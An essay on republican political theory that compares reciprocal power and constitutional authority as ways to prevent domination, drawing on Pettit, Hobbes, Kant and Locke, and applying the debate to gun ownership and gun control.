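# Countervailing power and constitutional constraint as ways to prevent domination

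## What domination is and two ways to prevent it

In republican political theory, domination is one party's capacity to interfere in another's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not that party ever does so. Republicans in this sense, which is unrelated to the modern American party, hold that people are free only when nobody has such a capacity over them, a condition they call non-domination. Their tradition runs from the Roman republic through seventeenth-century England to the American and French revolutions. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, restated it for modern readers in the essay *Freedom as Antipower* (1996; published in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder*, 2010).

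There are two main ways to prevent domination. People can have enough power of their own to punish each other for interfering, or a strong authority can protect everyone while being bound by rules it cannot escape. Each has a weakness, because people who can retaliate can also attack first, and an authority able to protect everyone can usually oppress them too.

The standard example of domination is the slave of a kind master. Suppose the master never gives an unwelcome order and the slave spends his days as he pleases. On the more familiar view of freedom as non-interference, the slave is free, because nobody obstructs, threatens or deceives him. Republicans reply that he does as he pleases only as long as his master allows it. Richard Price, who defended the American colonists in the 1770s, wrote that people under the power of masters are not free, however fairly and kindly their masters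 treat them.

Isaiah Berlin, who gave the non-interference view its best-known modern form, pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion. Even if he leaves every door open, the person walking through still depends on his goodwill. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes a workplace with the same structure. He holds that a worker has latitude but lacks liberty when an employer has the power to fire them for speaking for or against the government, even if the employer lets them say anything at election time.

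Interference can also occur without domination. A court that jails a burglar interferes with him drastically, and anyone who measures freedom by non-interference must count the sentence as a loss of liberty, though perhaps one worth bearing. Jeremy Bentham accepted that every coercive law reduces liberty in this way. Republicans hold that the court does not dominate the burglar as long as it could not have imposed the sentence on a whim.

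This difference mattered in the quarrel over the American colonies. Joseph Priestley argued that a power to make the colonists pay one penny was also a power to make them pay their last penny. John Lind, a pamphleteer for Lord North, answered that the same people held the same power over subjects in every other part of the empire. Lind's answer works if freedom is non-interference, because the same tax interferes equally with everyone who pays it. But Priestley was objecting to the colonists' lack of control over their rulers. He thought people had enough control when those who taxed them also taxed themselves, and the colonists did not have even that much control.

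### Pettit's three conditions

Under the 1996 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choice worse. The interferer might remove an option, attach a penalty to it or mislead the person about it. Force, threats and covert manipulation count as interference, but bribes and accidents do not. Whether an act makes a choice worse depends on what would normally happen. In Pettit's example, a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed drug interferes with the patient, even though he has only withheld something. Interference doesn't have to be wrong. A trader who deliberately undercuts a rival to take his customers interferes with him, but may be within his rights.

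Impunity means that the victim has no means of defence, nobody punishes the interferer, and he owes no one an explanation. "At will" means that he can interfere whenever he likes, without waiting for an independent event, such as a conviction, to license it. Power with both features is arbitrary, because only the holder's own will or judgement checks it. Few people outside slavery and despotism have ever had it in full, but many have had a good deal of it, such as the husband who can beat his wife and risk no more than mild disapproval from the neighbours, or the jailer who mistreats inmates and barely hides it.

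The third condition limits domination to certain choices. An employer may dominate a worker at work but have no power over her choices at home. Domination therefore varies in scope, depending on how many choices it covers and how much they matter. It also varies in intensity, depending on how arbitrary the power is. Domination does not depend on how the relation began. A worker may sign her contract freely and still be at her employer's mercy afterwards, and Pettit suspects that this is why earlier believers in non-domination consistently refused to recognise contracts of slavery.

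A master's kindness does not reduce his domination if he merely happens to be good-natured. The domination becomes a little less intense if he accepts a code of honour and accepts that others may hold him to it, because he then exposes himself to rebuke and no longer has complete impunity.

William Paley objected in the 1780s that a definition of this kind makes liberty unattainable and stirs up complaints that no government could satisfy. He would be right if domination were all or nothing, since nobody is perfectly safe from everyone. Pettit answers that it comes in degrees. The ability to interfere may be fleeting, like a mugger's, or rest on a lasting advantage; it may allow heavy or light penalties and face many or few obstacles. He also proposes that republicans aim for a rough threshold short of absolute safety, which he calls the eyeball test. People have enough protection in their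 basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and changing jobs, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear anyone's power to interfere or to defer to it. What counts as a good reason depends on local standards, so the test will not settle close cases.

### Why the capacity must be ready and its holder an agent

Pettit distinguishes a ready capacity to interfere from a merely virtual one, which does not yet amount to domination. He illustrates the difference with an old joke about a man who, when asked if he plays the piano, says he doesn't know because he has never tried. Strangers who could overpower someone if they organised themselves have only a virtual capacity to interfere, and so does a strong man who doesn't know that his potential victim exists.

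Without this restriction the concept would be of little use, because nearly everyone would count as dominated by some combination of other people that might form one day. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2023 that republicans cannot avoid this result. Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, that person is dominated, however unlikely the interference. If it is only possible *that* such an agent will come to exist, the person faces a risk, which is worth worrying about in proportion to its probability.

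The reply seems right, but the difference between a risk of domination and actual domination is smaller than it first looks. Pettit's own example is a newcomer who walks into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back him in taunting the newcomer or ordering him out, the group already dominates the newcomer, even without a leader or a plan. If all the customers would be willing to do this but none knows that the others would, the group does not dominate the newcomer. The two cases differ only in what the customers know about each other, and that could change quickly.

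The holder of the power must also be an agent, such as a person, a company, a local council or a majority acting together. A system or a network cannot dominate people, because dominating power is intentional, meaning that someone could deserve praise or blame for how it is used. Poverty and racist norms still matter on this view, since they leave people exposed to agents who can interfere with them. By 2024 Pettit was willing to call this "structural domination", but he still held that the harm lies in what the structures enable particular agents to do.

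### Private and public domination

Some domination is between private parties, such as husband and wife, employer and worker, or corporation and consumer. Pettit calls this horizontal domination, and he calls the state's domination of its citizens vertical. Earlier republicans wrote more about the vertical kind, with kings and despots in mind. The two are hard to treat separately because the usual remedy for private domination is law, which a state must enforce, and any state with the means to protect its citizens probably has the means to dominate them.

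According to the 1996 essay, a state avoids dominating people when its officials cannot interfere at will and with impunity. A judge, for example, may have no discretion, or her decisions may be subject to appeal, so that she would face sanctions if she used her discretion to hurt a defendant. Pettit admits that this condition is demanding.

Binding each official to the law is also not enough. Suppose that judges have no arbitrary power and faithfully apply a law that discriminates against a minority. Such a law normally comes from a legislature, which has some arbitrary power over the people the law disfavours. Checks on the officials who apply laws do not determine who controls the laws. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit draws the stronger conclusion that a state avoids dominating people only if they control it.

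### Antipower

In 1996, Pettit used the name "antipower" for what exists when institutions remove some forms of domination without creating new ones. Giving slaves power over their former masters would not create antipower, because the former masters would then be dominated instead.

Pettit defined antipower by its result and described two ways of reaching it. The word is easily misread as meaning equal power, or the power of one group to oppose another. In *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, Macdonald remarks that Pettit's original essay leaves it unclear whether antipower is an institution, a function of institutions or a form of social agency. She deliberately recasts it as a form of agency, centred on collective action that counteracts public power, a reconstruction that may be useful for her subject, global politics.

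One way to prevent domination is reciprocal power. If X has power over Y in one respect and Y has power over X in another, each can retaliate if the other interferes. Neither can then interfere with impunity, so neither dominates the other. The other way is a constitutional authority that punishes X for interfering with Y, which removes X's power over Y. The authority does not dominate X either, provided that it cannot interfere with X at will and with impunity. Here X and Y need not be equally strong, and the authority may be far stronger than both.

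Both ways depend on the premise that the total amount of dominating power is not fixed. Pettit argues that the threat of a penalty can cancel one person's power over another without creating a new master. If the total were fixed, people could at best hope to divide it fairly, leaving each person partly master and partly slave.

The two approaches prevent domination in somewhat different ways. Reciprocal power removes impunity, but each party can still interfere with the other at will and face punishment only afterwards, if the other manages to impose it. Where punishment is uncertain, both may remain exposed to each other's will, which amounts to mutual domination.

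Antipower, as Pettit uses the term, is protection from domination, and two people can have it equally even if one is much richer than the other. Some people understandably confuse it with equal power, because Pettit argues that maximising antipower will usually mean equalising it. Extra police protection or bargaining strength for a few people makes them harder to resist, and so reduces everyone else's antipower.

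In a footnote, he also mentions an anti-statist argument for shrinking the state to a minimum and letting people with different kinds of power resist one another. He says he is not inclined to give it much credit, but does not argue the point there. One reason may be that, as he suggests in another passage, a society in which people fended each other off through burdensome self-protection might contain little domination and still be bleak, with few choices left to make. He compared the two strategies directly a year later, in his 1997 book *Republicanism*.

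Pettit sorts the institutions that might promote antipower into three families:

- Protective institutions shield the weak from the resources of the strong. The criminal justice system is the main example.
- Regulatory institutions limit what the strong may do with their resources, as rules against unfair dismissal limit employers.
- Empowering institutions give the weak resources of their own. Legal aid, for instance, means that someone in trouble with the law is not at a lawyer's mercy.

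Pettit calls the three compatible and leaves it to empirical research to find which mixture works best. They also don't divide neatly between the two routes to antipower. Legal aid, for example, gives defendants more power of their own, but the state funds it, and it is worth little without a court that has to hear them. Some protection comes from outside the state, and trade unions, consumer groups and neighbours often matter more than formal measures. Pettit thinks there is probably a point past which further protection would require police powers that threaten more domination than they prevent.

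Three questions therefore apply to any arrangement: who could interfere with whom, what would deter them, and who restrains those who do the deterring. The kind master could interfere with his slave and nothing would deter him, so the third question doesn't arise. A violent husband risks arrest if the police can protect his wife. But the officer who can arrest him could also threaten her, so someone has to be able to discipline the officer.

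## Pettit's argument that equal power needs a constitution behind it

In the 1996 essay, Pettit treated reciprocal power and constitutional authority as alternatives and did not say which was better. He claimed only that both can work, because the total amount of dominating power is not fixed and the threat of a penalty can cancel such power.

Taken alone, this suggests that people of roughly equal strength have no need of a constitution. A year later Pettit, in *Republicanism*, rejected that conclusion. He compared what he now called the strategy of reciprocal power with the strategy of constitutional provision, and he clearly preferred the constitution. His argument, most of which is in the book's third chapter, runs roughly as follows:

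1. People who rely on reciprocal power must each have the means to resist interference by the others.
2. None of them can be sure that the others will use those means only in defence, so arming, and sometimes attacking first, looks safer than disarming alone.
3. When everyone reasons this way, they end up fighting, or they keep a peace in which self-defence uses up much of what they could otherwise do.
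4. An authority can supply the penalties instead, and it need not dominate anyone if rules stop it from interfering at will and with impunity.
5. People who want a wide range of choices, free of domination, therefore do better under such an authority.

Pettit writes that if everyone tries to protect themselves, the result is "bound to be a war of all against all", because people will "individually act in a way that is collectively self-defeating". Yet in the same passage he concedes that people might enjoy non-domination under reciprocal power, as long as no person or group became dominant. Even then, he writes, the range and ease of their choices "would be savagely reduced".

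These remarks are hard to reconcile if they describe the same situation. Pettit probably thinks that reciprocal power could remove domination if the balance held, but that in practice it would seldom last and war would follow. Even if it did last, he thinks people would have fewer undominated choices than under a good constitution.

Pettit was already wary of decentralised power in his 1996 essay, so his 1997 book is only a limited departure from it. In the essay, he suggested that people who relied on burdensome self-protection could widen their choices by moving to a system of legal protection for everyone. In the book, he added an explanation of why self-protection tends to escalate and drew a definite conclusion from it.

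He also raised the standard for reciprocal power. In the essay, each party only had to be able to punish the other for interfering. In the book, each must have the resources to resist every act of interference effectively. A tenant who withholds rent after her landlord lets himself into her flat has punished him, but she hasn't kept him out. Most real cases of reciprocal power, like hers, depend on deterrence.

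### How a first strike undoes deterrence

Suppose A would gain 10 by interfering with B, for example by seizing a field they both use. B can retaliate, but succeeds only half the time, and A loses 30 when B succeeds. A's expected loss is 30 × 1/2 = 15, more than the gain of 10, so the threat deters A.

Now suppose that A can first attack B's means of retaliation, perhaps by stealing his weapons or turning his friends against him. If this cuts B's chance of success to one in five, A's expected loss falls to 6 and A gains by interfering. B's power to retaliate was enough to deter A only as long as A couldn't attack it.

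| Situation | Chance that A pays 30 | A's expected cost | A's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B can retaliate | 1/2 | 15 | −5 |
| A strikes first | 1/5 | 6 | +4 |
| Effective court | 3/5 | 18 | −8 |
| Weak court | 1/5 | 6 | +4 |

With these amounts, A holds back whenever the chance of paying is above one in three, so a first strike is dangerous only if it lowers the chance below that level. If B keeps his weapons where A cannot find them, the balance may last.

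The balance can fail even if no one is greedy. Suppose that striking first also means A loses 6 in effort and trade. Attacking would then leave A 2 worse off than peace, so he would leave B alone if he trusted him. But if B struck first, A would lose 20. Once A thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance of this, waiting has an expected loss above 2, and attacking becomes the better choice, assuming that it removes the danger. B can make the same calculation about A. Each also knows that the other can make it, which gives both a further reason for suspicion. People who would all prefer peace can therefore behave in the self-defeating way that Pettit describes.

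A court changes A's calculation because its power to punish doesn't depend on B's strength. If it imposes the penalty of 30 in three cases out of five, A's expected penalty is 18, and disarming B doesn't reduce it. A would have to disable the court, which is normally much harder. The court also protects A, since B faces the same penalty for attacking him. Each therefore has less reason to fear the other and can spend less on defence.

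But the court has to be effective. If it punishes only one offender in five, A's expected penalty is 6, and A will interfere. B may then be worse off than he was without the court. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit describes the state as exercising monopoly power over its members, and such a state normally forbids private retaliation. B would have exchanged a one-in-two chance of punishing A for a one-in-five chance that the court will. Pettit's comparison favours a constitution only where the authority can enforce the law reasonably well, and it may favour self-protection for people whom the police ignore.

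The two-person case also makes reciprocal power look easier to achieve than it is. If three people are equally strong, any two can combine against the third, so equality between individuals gives no one security. Each person's best protection may be to find an ally before the others do. This is why Pettit's proviso that no group becomes dominant matters. To satisfy it, someone would have to prevent alliances or balance each alliance with another.

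Equal resources can also fail to produce equal power. Pettit observed that a reputation for being intractable, or even irrational, is itself a resource, because it lets someone force a hard bargain. In the example, if B believes that A doesn't care about losing 30, B may give way even though he could retaliate. Pettit also noted that people can usually see the strength, money or connections that give others power over them, but may not see manipulation behind the scenes. B cannot retaliate against interference he hasn't noticed. An authority with investigators might discover it, but that role also gives officials a reason to look into people's private dealings.

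### Hobbes on equal vulnerability

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that equality between people leads to war when there is no common power over them. He thought people were roughly equal in the respect that mattered most, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by secret scheming or by joining with others. People who are equal in ability also have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot share it, they become enemies.

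Each then has reason to act before the other does. Hobbes called this distrust "diffidence", and he thought that the most reasonable way for anyone to make himself secure was anticipation, meaning acting first by force or trickery. He added that because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, others who would happily live within modest bounds cannot survive for long by only defending themselves, and have to increase their own power too. In the example, a few people who enjoy conquest could easily raise A's suspicion of B above one in ten.

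Hobbes supports Pettit's claim that self-protection escalates, but his remedy was an absolute sovereign rather than the kind of authority Pettit recommends. He also rejected the republican idea of freedom. In *Liberalism and Republicanism*, Pettit (1993) recounts Hobbes's claim that someone living under a despot in Constantinople could be as free as a citizen of the republic of Lucca. The republican James Harrington replied that this confused freedom from the laws with freedom by the laws. Pettit takes him to mean that the citizen of Lucca is secure against interference, while the subject in Constantinople escapes it only if he is lucky, clever or fawning enough.

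Hobbes's remedy would therefore put everyone in the position of the kind master's slave. He insisted on it because he thought sovereignty could not be divided. He compared a mixed government to a man with other men growing out of his sides, each with a head and stomach of his own. If he was right, nobody could bind the authority that keeps the peace, and the argument for constitutional provision would fail at its fourth step.

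Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, answers that a state does need a single final source of law, but that no one body within it has to be that source. The legislature, courts, executive and electorate can together make up the sovereign if they work under rules that produce a coherent body of law. Looking for the sovereign among them is like touring the Oxford colleges and then asking to see the university. Pettit seems right that a sovereign can have parts, but this doesn't show that the parts will restrain one another.

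### Kant on judging one's own case

In Hobbes's account, people fight because they want the same things, distrust each other or seek glory. If everyone were fair-minded and knew that everyone else was too, most of his argument would no longer apply. Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that such people would still need a public authority. He wrote that even good and law-abiding people can never be secure against violence from one another until they live under public law, because each has a right to do what seems right and good to him without depending on anyone else's opinion.

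Two honest farmers who have always treated a stream as the boundary between their fields might disagree after a flood moves it fifty metres east. One thinks the boundary moved with the stream, the other thinks it stayed where it was, and each regards the other as a trespasser. If either puts up a fence, he imposes his own judgement on a neighbour who has as much right to judge as he does. Equal strength doesn't settle who owns the land. It may keep both farmers off it, or leave it to the one willing to risk more.

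The same difficulty affects punishment. When B retaliates against A, B decides that A did wrong, how badly, and what the penalty should be. If A disagrees, he will see the retaliation as a new attack and feel entitled to answer it. The numerical example left this out by assuming that everyone could recognise interference and that B's retaliation ended the matter.

In *Force and Freedom* (2009), an influential modern interpretation of Kant, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein reads him as identifying three defects in a world without public authority. First, someone who claims a piece of land puts everyone else under a duty by his own choice alone. Second, he has no assurance that others will respect his claim if he respects theirs. Third, general principles don't determine who is right in a particular case. A legislature addresses the first defect, an executive the second and a court the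 third. More weapons, or a more equal distribution of them, would at best help with assurance.

Kant's argument is not part of Pettit's case. In his 2026 paper on subordination, Pettit mentions that a critic groups Kantians with republicans, but says he does not address Kantian claims there. The two arguments fit together well, though, because private judgement backed by force is close to what republicans mean by arbitrary power. Anyone who accepts that connection has a reason to support public courts, and that reason would hold if deterrence worked perfectly.

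This reason is still limited. It applies most clearly where people can honestly disagree about their rights, such as in disputes over boundaries, contracts and compensation, and less clearly to a man who beats his wife, since there is no reasonable dispute about whether he may. Two farmers might also agree on an arbitrator without setting up a state. Kant's supporters would say that this arrangement is insecure because whichever farmer loses can refuse the ruling. That is often true, but it relies on a prediction about behaviour, and the argument from honest disagreement was supposed to work without one.

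### Whether constitutions are necessary or only usually better

Pettit's 1997 argument does not show that a constitution is necessary. The claim that people will arm and attack first is a prediction, which holds only if a first strike would be effective, people suspect one another, and nobody can guarantee retaliation. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear missiles on hidden submarines so that neither could expect to escape retaliation by striking first. They did not fight each other directly, even though neither submitted to a common authority.

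But this is a weak case for reciprocal power, because the weapons were extremely expensive and an accident or a misread warning could have killed millions of people. More generally, Pettit argued in *Republicanism* that states which protect themselves by threat and counter-threat have to spend more and more on their armed forces, which leaves their citizens with fewer choices. The European alliances formed before 1914 are a worse case, since each bloc's attempts to secure itself alarmed the other and helped turn a crisis in the Balkans into a general war.

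Hobbes noticed that the lack of a common power is less disastrous for states than for individuals. He wrote that kings are always watching each other with weapons pointed, like gladiators, yet their subjects can carry on their trades behind the frontier. A state can defend its people while most of them do other things, but a person living alone has to guard himself. The burden of reciprocal power therefore depends on who the parties are, and large organisations may be able to sustain it where individuals could not.

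Pettit has also recommended something close to it. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), he argued against a world state, partly because powerful countries would refuse to obey it. His example was the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling that the United States had broken international law by supporting guerrillas in Nicaragua and mining the country's ports. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction. Pettit proposed that weaker states should form blocs strong enough to bargain with powerful ones, and that all states should support international agencies and shared norms.

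The proposal is consistent with Pettit's 1997 argument if that argument was comparative, even though a bloc formed in self-defence can start the escalation he described there. On that reading, constitutional provision is better where people can build an authority that is both effective and bound by rules. Where they cannot, reciprocal power with some agreed norms may be the best protection available, though it leaves the weaker parties partly exposed.

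Pettit's language in his 1993 article also fits this reading. He called the rule of law a crucial element in "the standard way" of bringing liberty into existence, which leaves room for other ways. He allowed that a badly designed law could weaken a civic culture that already protected people, and that unusually powerful or persuasive individuals might be more secure without a law that treats them like everyone else. He claimed that a well-designed rule of law makes most people more secure.

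The strength of Pettit's argument also depends on what counts as domination. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, argues that a good theory must include unequal power as a separate condition. On that view, equals cannot dominate each other, even if each could do the other great harm. Reciprocal power would then remove domination as long as it stayed equal, and the case for a constitution would rest on the risk of war, the burden of self-defence and the likelihood that equality would break down. These grounds seem strong even if equals cannot dominate each other.

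Laws also take options away, but Pettit argues that a law which people control does not make them unfree. It makes them merely "non-free" to do what it forbids, much as they are non-free to cross a flooded river. He bases this distinction on the view, shared with Kant and Rousseau, that subjection to another person's will is worse than a lack of options. Yet people also lose options when they spend time and money guarding themselves. If these losses count against reciprocal power, then unnecessary laws and heavy taxes should count against constitutional provision. Pettit's preference for the constitution is plausible because one police force usually costs much less than a private guard at every door, though this will not be true of every government.

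### The protector as a new danger

John Locke gave the classic reply to Hobbes in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He thought it absurd to suppose that people would guard against harm from polecats and foxes but consider it safe to be devoured by lions. If nothing binds the authority that protects A and B, they have exchanged several possible attackers they could sometimes resist for one they cannot.

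In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit relies on popular control of the state, which citizens must share equally, to guard against this danger. He compares such a state to the crew of Ulysses, who tie him to the mast on his own instructions so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he begs them to untie him, they pull the ropes tighter. They interfere with him severely, but on his terms.

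The comparison explains how coercion can occur without domination, but citizens are in a much weaker position than Ulysses. He chose the restraint himself, knew what it would involve and could expect it to end once the ship had passed the Sirens. A citizen has one vote among millions, did not choose to be born under the state, and may have voted against the law that officials are enforcing. She controls the state only jointly with others, who may want it to do something she fears.

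Judges create a similar difficulty. The political theorist Richard Bellamy objected to Pettit's earlier theory on the grounds that judges can interpret a constitution according to their own moral and political views and override what elected representatives decide, so their rule would be arbitrary too. This is a problem for anyone who relies on Kant, because his reason for having a public judge was to avoid living under someone else's private opinion. Pettit can reply that a judge, unlike B when he retaliates, has to give reasons, follow rules that everyone knows and face appeals. That makes a considerable difference, but the highest court still has the last word in any particular case.

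The deterrence example also applies to officials. Suppose an official would gain 10 by abusing her power, and courts and voters have an even chance of imposing a penalty of 30. The expected penalty of 15 exceeds her gain, so she holds back. If she can first dismiss the judges, close the newspapers or arrest the opposition, she may reduce the chance of a penalty to one in five. The expected penalty then falls to 6, and she gains by abusing her power, just as A gained by disarming B before taking the field.

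Constitutional provision therefore moves the problem of the first strike from private life to the state. It improves on reciprocal power only if the people who restrain officials are harder to disarm than B was. A constitution can help by giving judges secure terms, fixing the dates of elections and dividing offices among people who have reasons to resist each other, as James Madison proposed for the United States. Citizens may also need enough power to resist the government themselves, but Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people with that much power could dominate any individual among them.

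## Gun ownership and the problem of mutual domination

Guns give people a similar capacity to harm one another, because a frail person with a pistol can kill a strong one almost as easily as the strong one can kill her. In *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt argued that people with equal power can all dominate one another. In his view, widespread gun ownership can therefore increase domination, even if it seems to create the reciprocal power that Pettit described in 1996. He concluded that republicans have a strong reason to support gun control.

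### Schmidt's Wild West

Schmidt uses the familiar republican idea that A dominates B when A has a power to interfere with B that B does not control. On this view, A need not be stronger than B. If B has the same kind of power over A, the domination is mutual.

His main example is an imaginary town in the Wild West where everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first almost certainly kills the other person. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law punishes the killer. As MacRae describes the case, the townspeople have perfectly equal power, yet any of them can kill anyone else with impunity. Each stays alive only because the others choose not to shoot, and in that respect resembles the kind master's slave.

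Gun owners can shoot back only if they survive the first shot. Suppose the first shot kills nine times out of ten and a surviving victim always hits the attacker. A and B can then each punish an attack by the other only one time in ten, so they have equal power to attack but hardly any power to retaliate. Schmidt's example therefore doesn't refute Pettit's claim that reciprocal power prevents domination, because Pettit assumed that each party could punish the other. It does show that giving everyone the same weapon is not enough to create reciprocal power.

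In a later article, Schmidt discusses prisoners with equal power over one another and writes, "Simple power equality does not guarantee good republican control." Owning a gun lets someone hurt her neighbour without giving her a say in whether he hurts her.

Real towns have laws against murder, so armed people there don't have the impunity of Schmidt's gunmen. But the penalty comes after the victim is dead, the police fail to solve many murders, and some killers don't care what happens afterwards. A law against murder penalizes killing but doesn't reduce people's capacity to kill. Gun control does reduce it, so a republican who accepts the idea of mutual domination has a reason to want gun control.

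The philosopher Jeff McMahan had already argued in the *New York Times* in 2012 that when most citizens can instantly kill anyone near them, everyone is less secure than if only an accountable police force had guns. A guest opinion in the Daily Herald, a Utah newspaper, combines his point with the republican argument about domination. It compares widespread gun ownership to living in a Clint Eastwood film, where nobody knows who might make the first move.

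This argument may apply too widely. Drivers and cooks with knives could also kill people near them, but few people feel unfree because of this. Similarly, if an armed mugger dominates everyone he could shoot, he dominates strangers on the street who have never noticed him, but if he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination is hardly different from interference. Pettit holds that a mugger can dominate his victim even if he has little power in society generally, while some other republicans reserve the term "domination" for power that social structures support.

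Schmidt's supporters can answer that domination comes in degrees. A pistol kills more reliably than a knife and from farther away, and people would lose far more by giving up cars than by giving up handguns. This answer seems reasonable, but it makes the case for gun control depend on weighing how much domination a weapon creates against what people would lose without it.

### Whether equals can dominate each other

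MacRae notes that until recently most theorists either included unequal power in their definition of domination or thought the definition implied it, because equals could deter each other. For example, Christopher McCammon's *Domination* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called domination an unconstrained, unjust imbalance of power. The corresponding sentence in the September 2025 revision refers only to unconstrained, unjust power.

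MacRae thinks that dropping the requirement of unequal power would change the concept far more than its critics realise. He gives three reasons:

- Theorists usually describe domination as servitude, mastery or a denial of equal status, and none of these descriptions fits people who are equally powerful.
- The concept would no longer pick out what is distinctively wrong in the standard cases, such as the kindly master or the decent husband in a patriarchal society, where one person is plainly the other's inferior.
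- It would become harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable, at least on the face of it, because some relations of equal but unchecked power don't seem to give anyone a complaint.

MacRae presents these as drawbacks of Schmidt's view, not as evidence that it is incoherent. The first reason is perhaps less damaging than it looks. Schmidt's townspeople fail Pettit's eyeball test because they have good reason to be afraid, even though they have no reason to defer to anyone as a superior.

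The second reason is stronger. The slave's complaint is partly that he has a master, and nobody in the Wild West town has one. Pettit's 2026 wording also fits unequal cases better, since he writes that laws should reduce "asymmetries of power". But his definition of domination requires only a power to interfere more or less at will, which the townspeople have.

Which side is right matters less for gun policy. Schmidt's town is a useful example because everyone in it is armed and equally skilled, but no real population is like that. Some people own several guns and others own none, and a person who carries one every day has an advantage over a neighbour who keeps hers in a safe. Even if MacRae is right that equals cannot dominate each other, an armed person may still dominate an unarmed one.

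### The republican case for being armed

Many earlier republicans thought that free people had to be armed. The Scottish politician Andrew Fletcher, who wanted young men to train in militia camps, called weapons "the only true badges of liberty" and saw no reason to deny them to anyone but a slave. On this view, being armed frees a person from depending on the goodwill of her neighbours and rulers. NU Political Review's *On Guns and Liberty* (2020), an essay in a student journal, quotes Fletcher's remark but rejects it, arguing that frequent shootings take away the security that freedom requires.

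Some modern philosophers defend gun ownership without using republican ideas. *The Moral Right to Keep and Bear Firearms*, for example, argues that people have a right to own weapons ranging from handguns to assault rifles because they have a right of self-defence. That argument depends on guns being a reasonable means of self-defence, not on whether anyone holds arbitrary power.

In *Arms as Insurance* (1999), Samuel Wheeler took a position closer to Fletcher's, arguing that citizens should be armed in case their government becomes tyrannical, because they may no longer be able to get weapons by the time tyranny is close. Pettit also gives resistance a role in *On the People's Terms*. He holds that people's control over a state can rest on their readiness to rise up against abuses and the government's readiness to back down, and he allows that resistance may be violent.

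McMahan replied, correctly, that people with handguns are no match for a modern army, but they may not have to fight one. In February 2014, Ukraine's security forces abandoned Kyiv after days of violence, and the *New York Times* reported that they left largely because they feared protesters were bringing in guns from captured armouries in Lviv. The better objection is that unarmed resistance is usually more effective. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan calculated that between 1900 and 2006 non-violent campaigns to change a regime succeeded well over twice as often as violent ones.

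Armed groups may also resist a government that isn't tyrannical. In 2014, armed supporters of the Nevada rancher Cliven Bundy confronted federal officers who were impounding his cattle, and the officers withdrew. Civic republicans should find this troubling, because a few armed men had more influence over the law than the voters who had to obey it.

The case for arms is much stronger where the state refuses to protect a minority from private violence. Nicholas Johnson, a legal scholar, describes one such case in *Negroes and the Gun* (2014). In 1957, Black residents of Monroe, North Carolina, asked to use the public swimming pool one or two days a week, because children had drowned in nearby swimming holes. The Ku Klux Klan responded by driving in convoys through Black neighbourhoods. When Klansmen threatened Albert Perry, the vice-president of the local NAACP, its president, Robert F. Williams,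 organised an armed guard at Perry's house. One night in October, a convoy approached, escorted by the chief of police. The guards fired, the Klansmen fled, and the city council then banned the convoys.

On Pettit's 1996 definition, the Klan dominated these families because it could attack them without expecting punishment. The guns gave it a reason to stop and led the council to make a rule that also protected people without guns. Charles Cobb, who worked in Mississippi for the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, has argued that the civil rights movement could not have won what it did without armed self-defence. Historians still dispute this, but armed guards helped some organisers stay alive while they registered voters.

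Johnson also records failures. When Luther Durrett tried to save his cousin from a lynch mob, the mob lynched him too. Martin Luther King Jr. relied on armed guards at his home until one nearly shot a delivery boy. In 1966, he let an armed group, the Deacons for Defense and Justice, protect a march, provided that nobody carried a weapon while marching.

A threatened family may have good reason to buy a gun, even if letting everyone buy one leaves people less free overall by also arming the mob. Many restrictions, such as waiting periods or safe-storage rules, would still have allowed Perry's neighbours to guard his house. But gun control can create arbitrary power if officials have discretion over who may be armed. Adam Winkler, a historian of American gun law, relates that King applied for a permit to carry a concealed weapon in 1956, after someone bombed his house. The Alabama authorities,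 who had discretion over such permits, refused. Republicans who favour gun control therefore have a reason to prefer fixed rules and a right of appeal.

### Whether deterrence removes domination

Defenders of gun ownership could reply to Schmidt that people in an armed society rarely shoot each other, because they know others may shoot back. Whether this is enough depends on what was wrong with the Wild West town. For Pettit, someone's power over you is a concern however unlikely he is to use it. If deterrence only makes an attack less likely, it does not remove that concern.

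But the expectation of punishment, unlike a gentle temper, takes away some of an attacker's impunity. Republicans have to accept this, because the law usually works the same way. A person willing to go to prison can still commit murder. Schmidt's supporters therefore can't dismiss deterrence just because the attacker can still choose to attack. They have to explain why the threat of a victim's gun is worse than the threat of a court.

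A court can still punish an attacker who kills his victim, and it should wait for a conviction before it does, whereas a gun owner can shoot whenever she decides to. The gun that protects her from her neighbour therefore also exposes him to her will. If each buys a gun for fear of the other, both may be less likely to be attacked but more dependent on each other's judgement.

According to Pettit, a person can be dominated without knowing it, as long as the person with the power knows he has it. A man with a hidden pistol may thus have power over the people around him, but the pistol deters only those who suspect he is carrying it. Widespread concealed carrying might still discourage attackers who can't tell who is armed.

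Deterrence seems to answer Schmidt where the threat of punishment is reliable and remains after the first shot. The guards in Monroe came close to this, because several defenders behind cover could shoot back even if the Klan killed one of them, and the Klansmen didn't want to die. But when two people face each other in a car park or a kitchen, whoever draws first may face no retaliation, and if one sees the other reach for a weapon, fear may lead him to shoot. A gun may still save a life there, but mainly by changing the odds.

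### Homicide in homes with handguns

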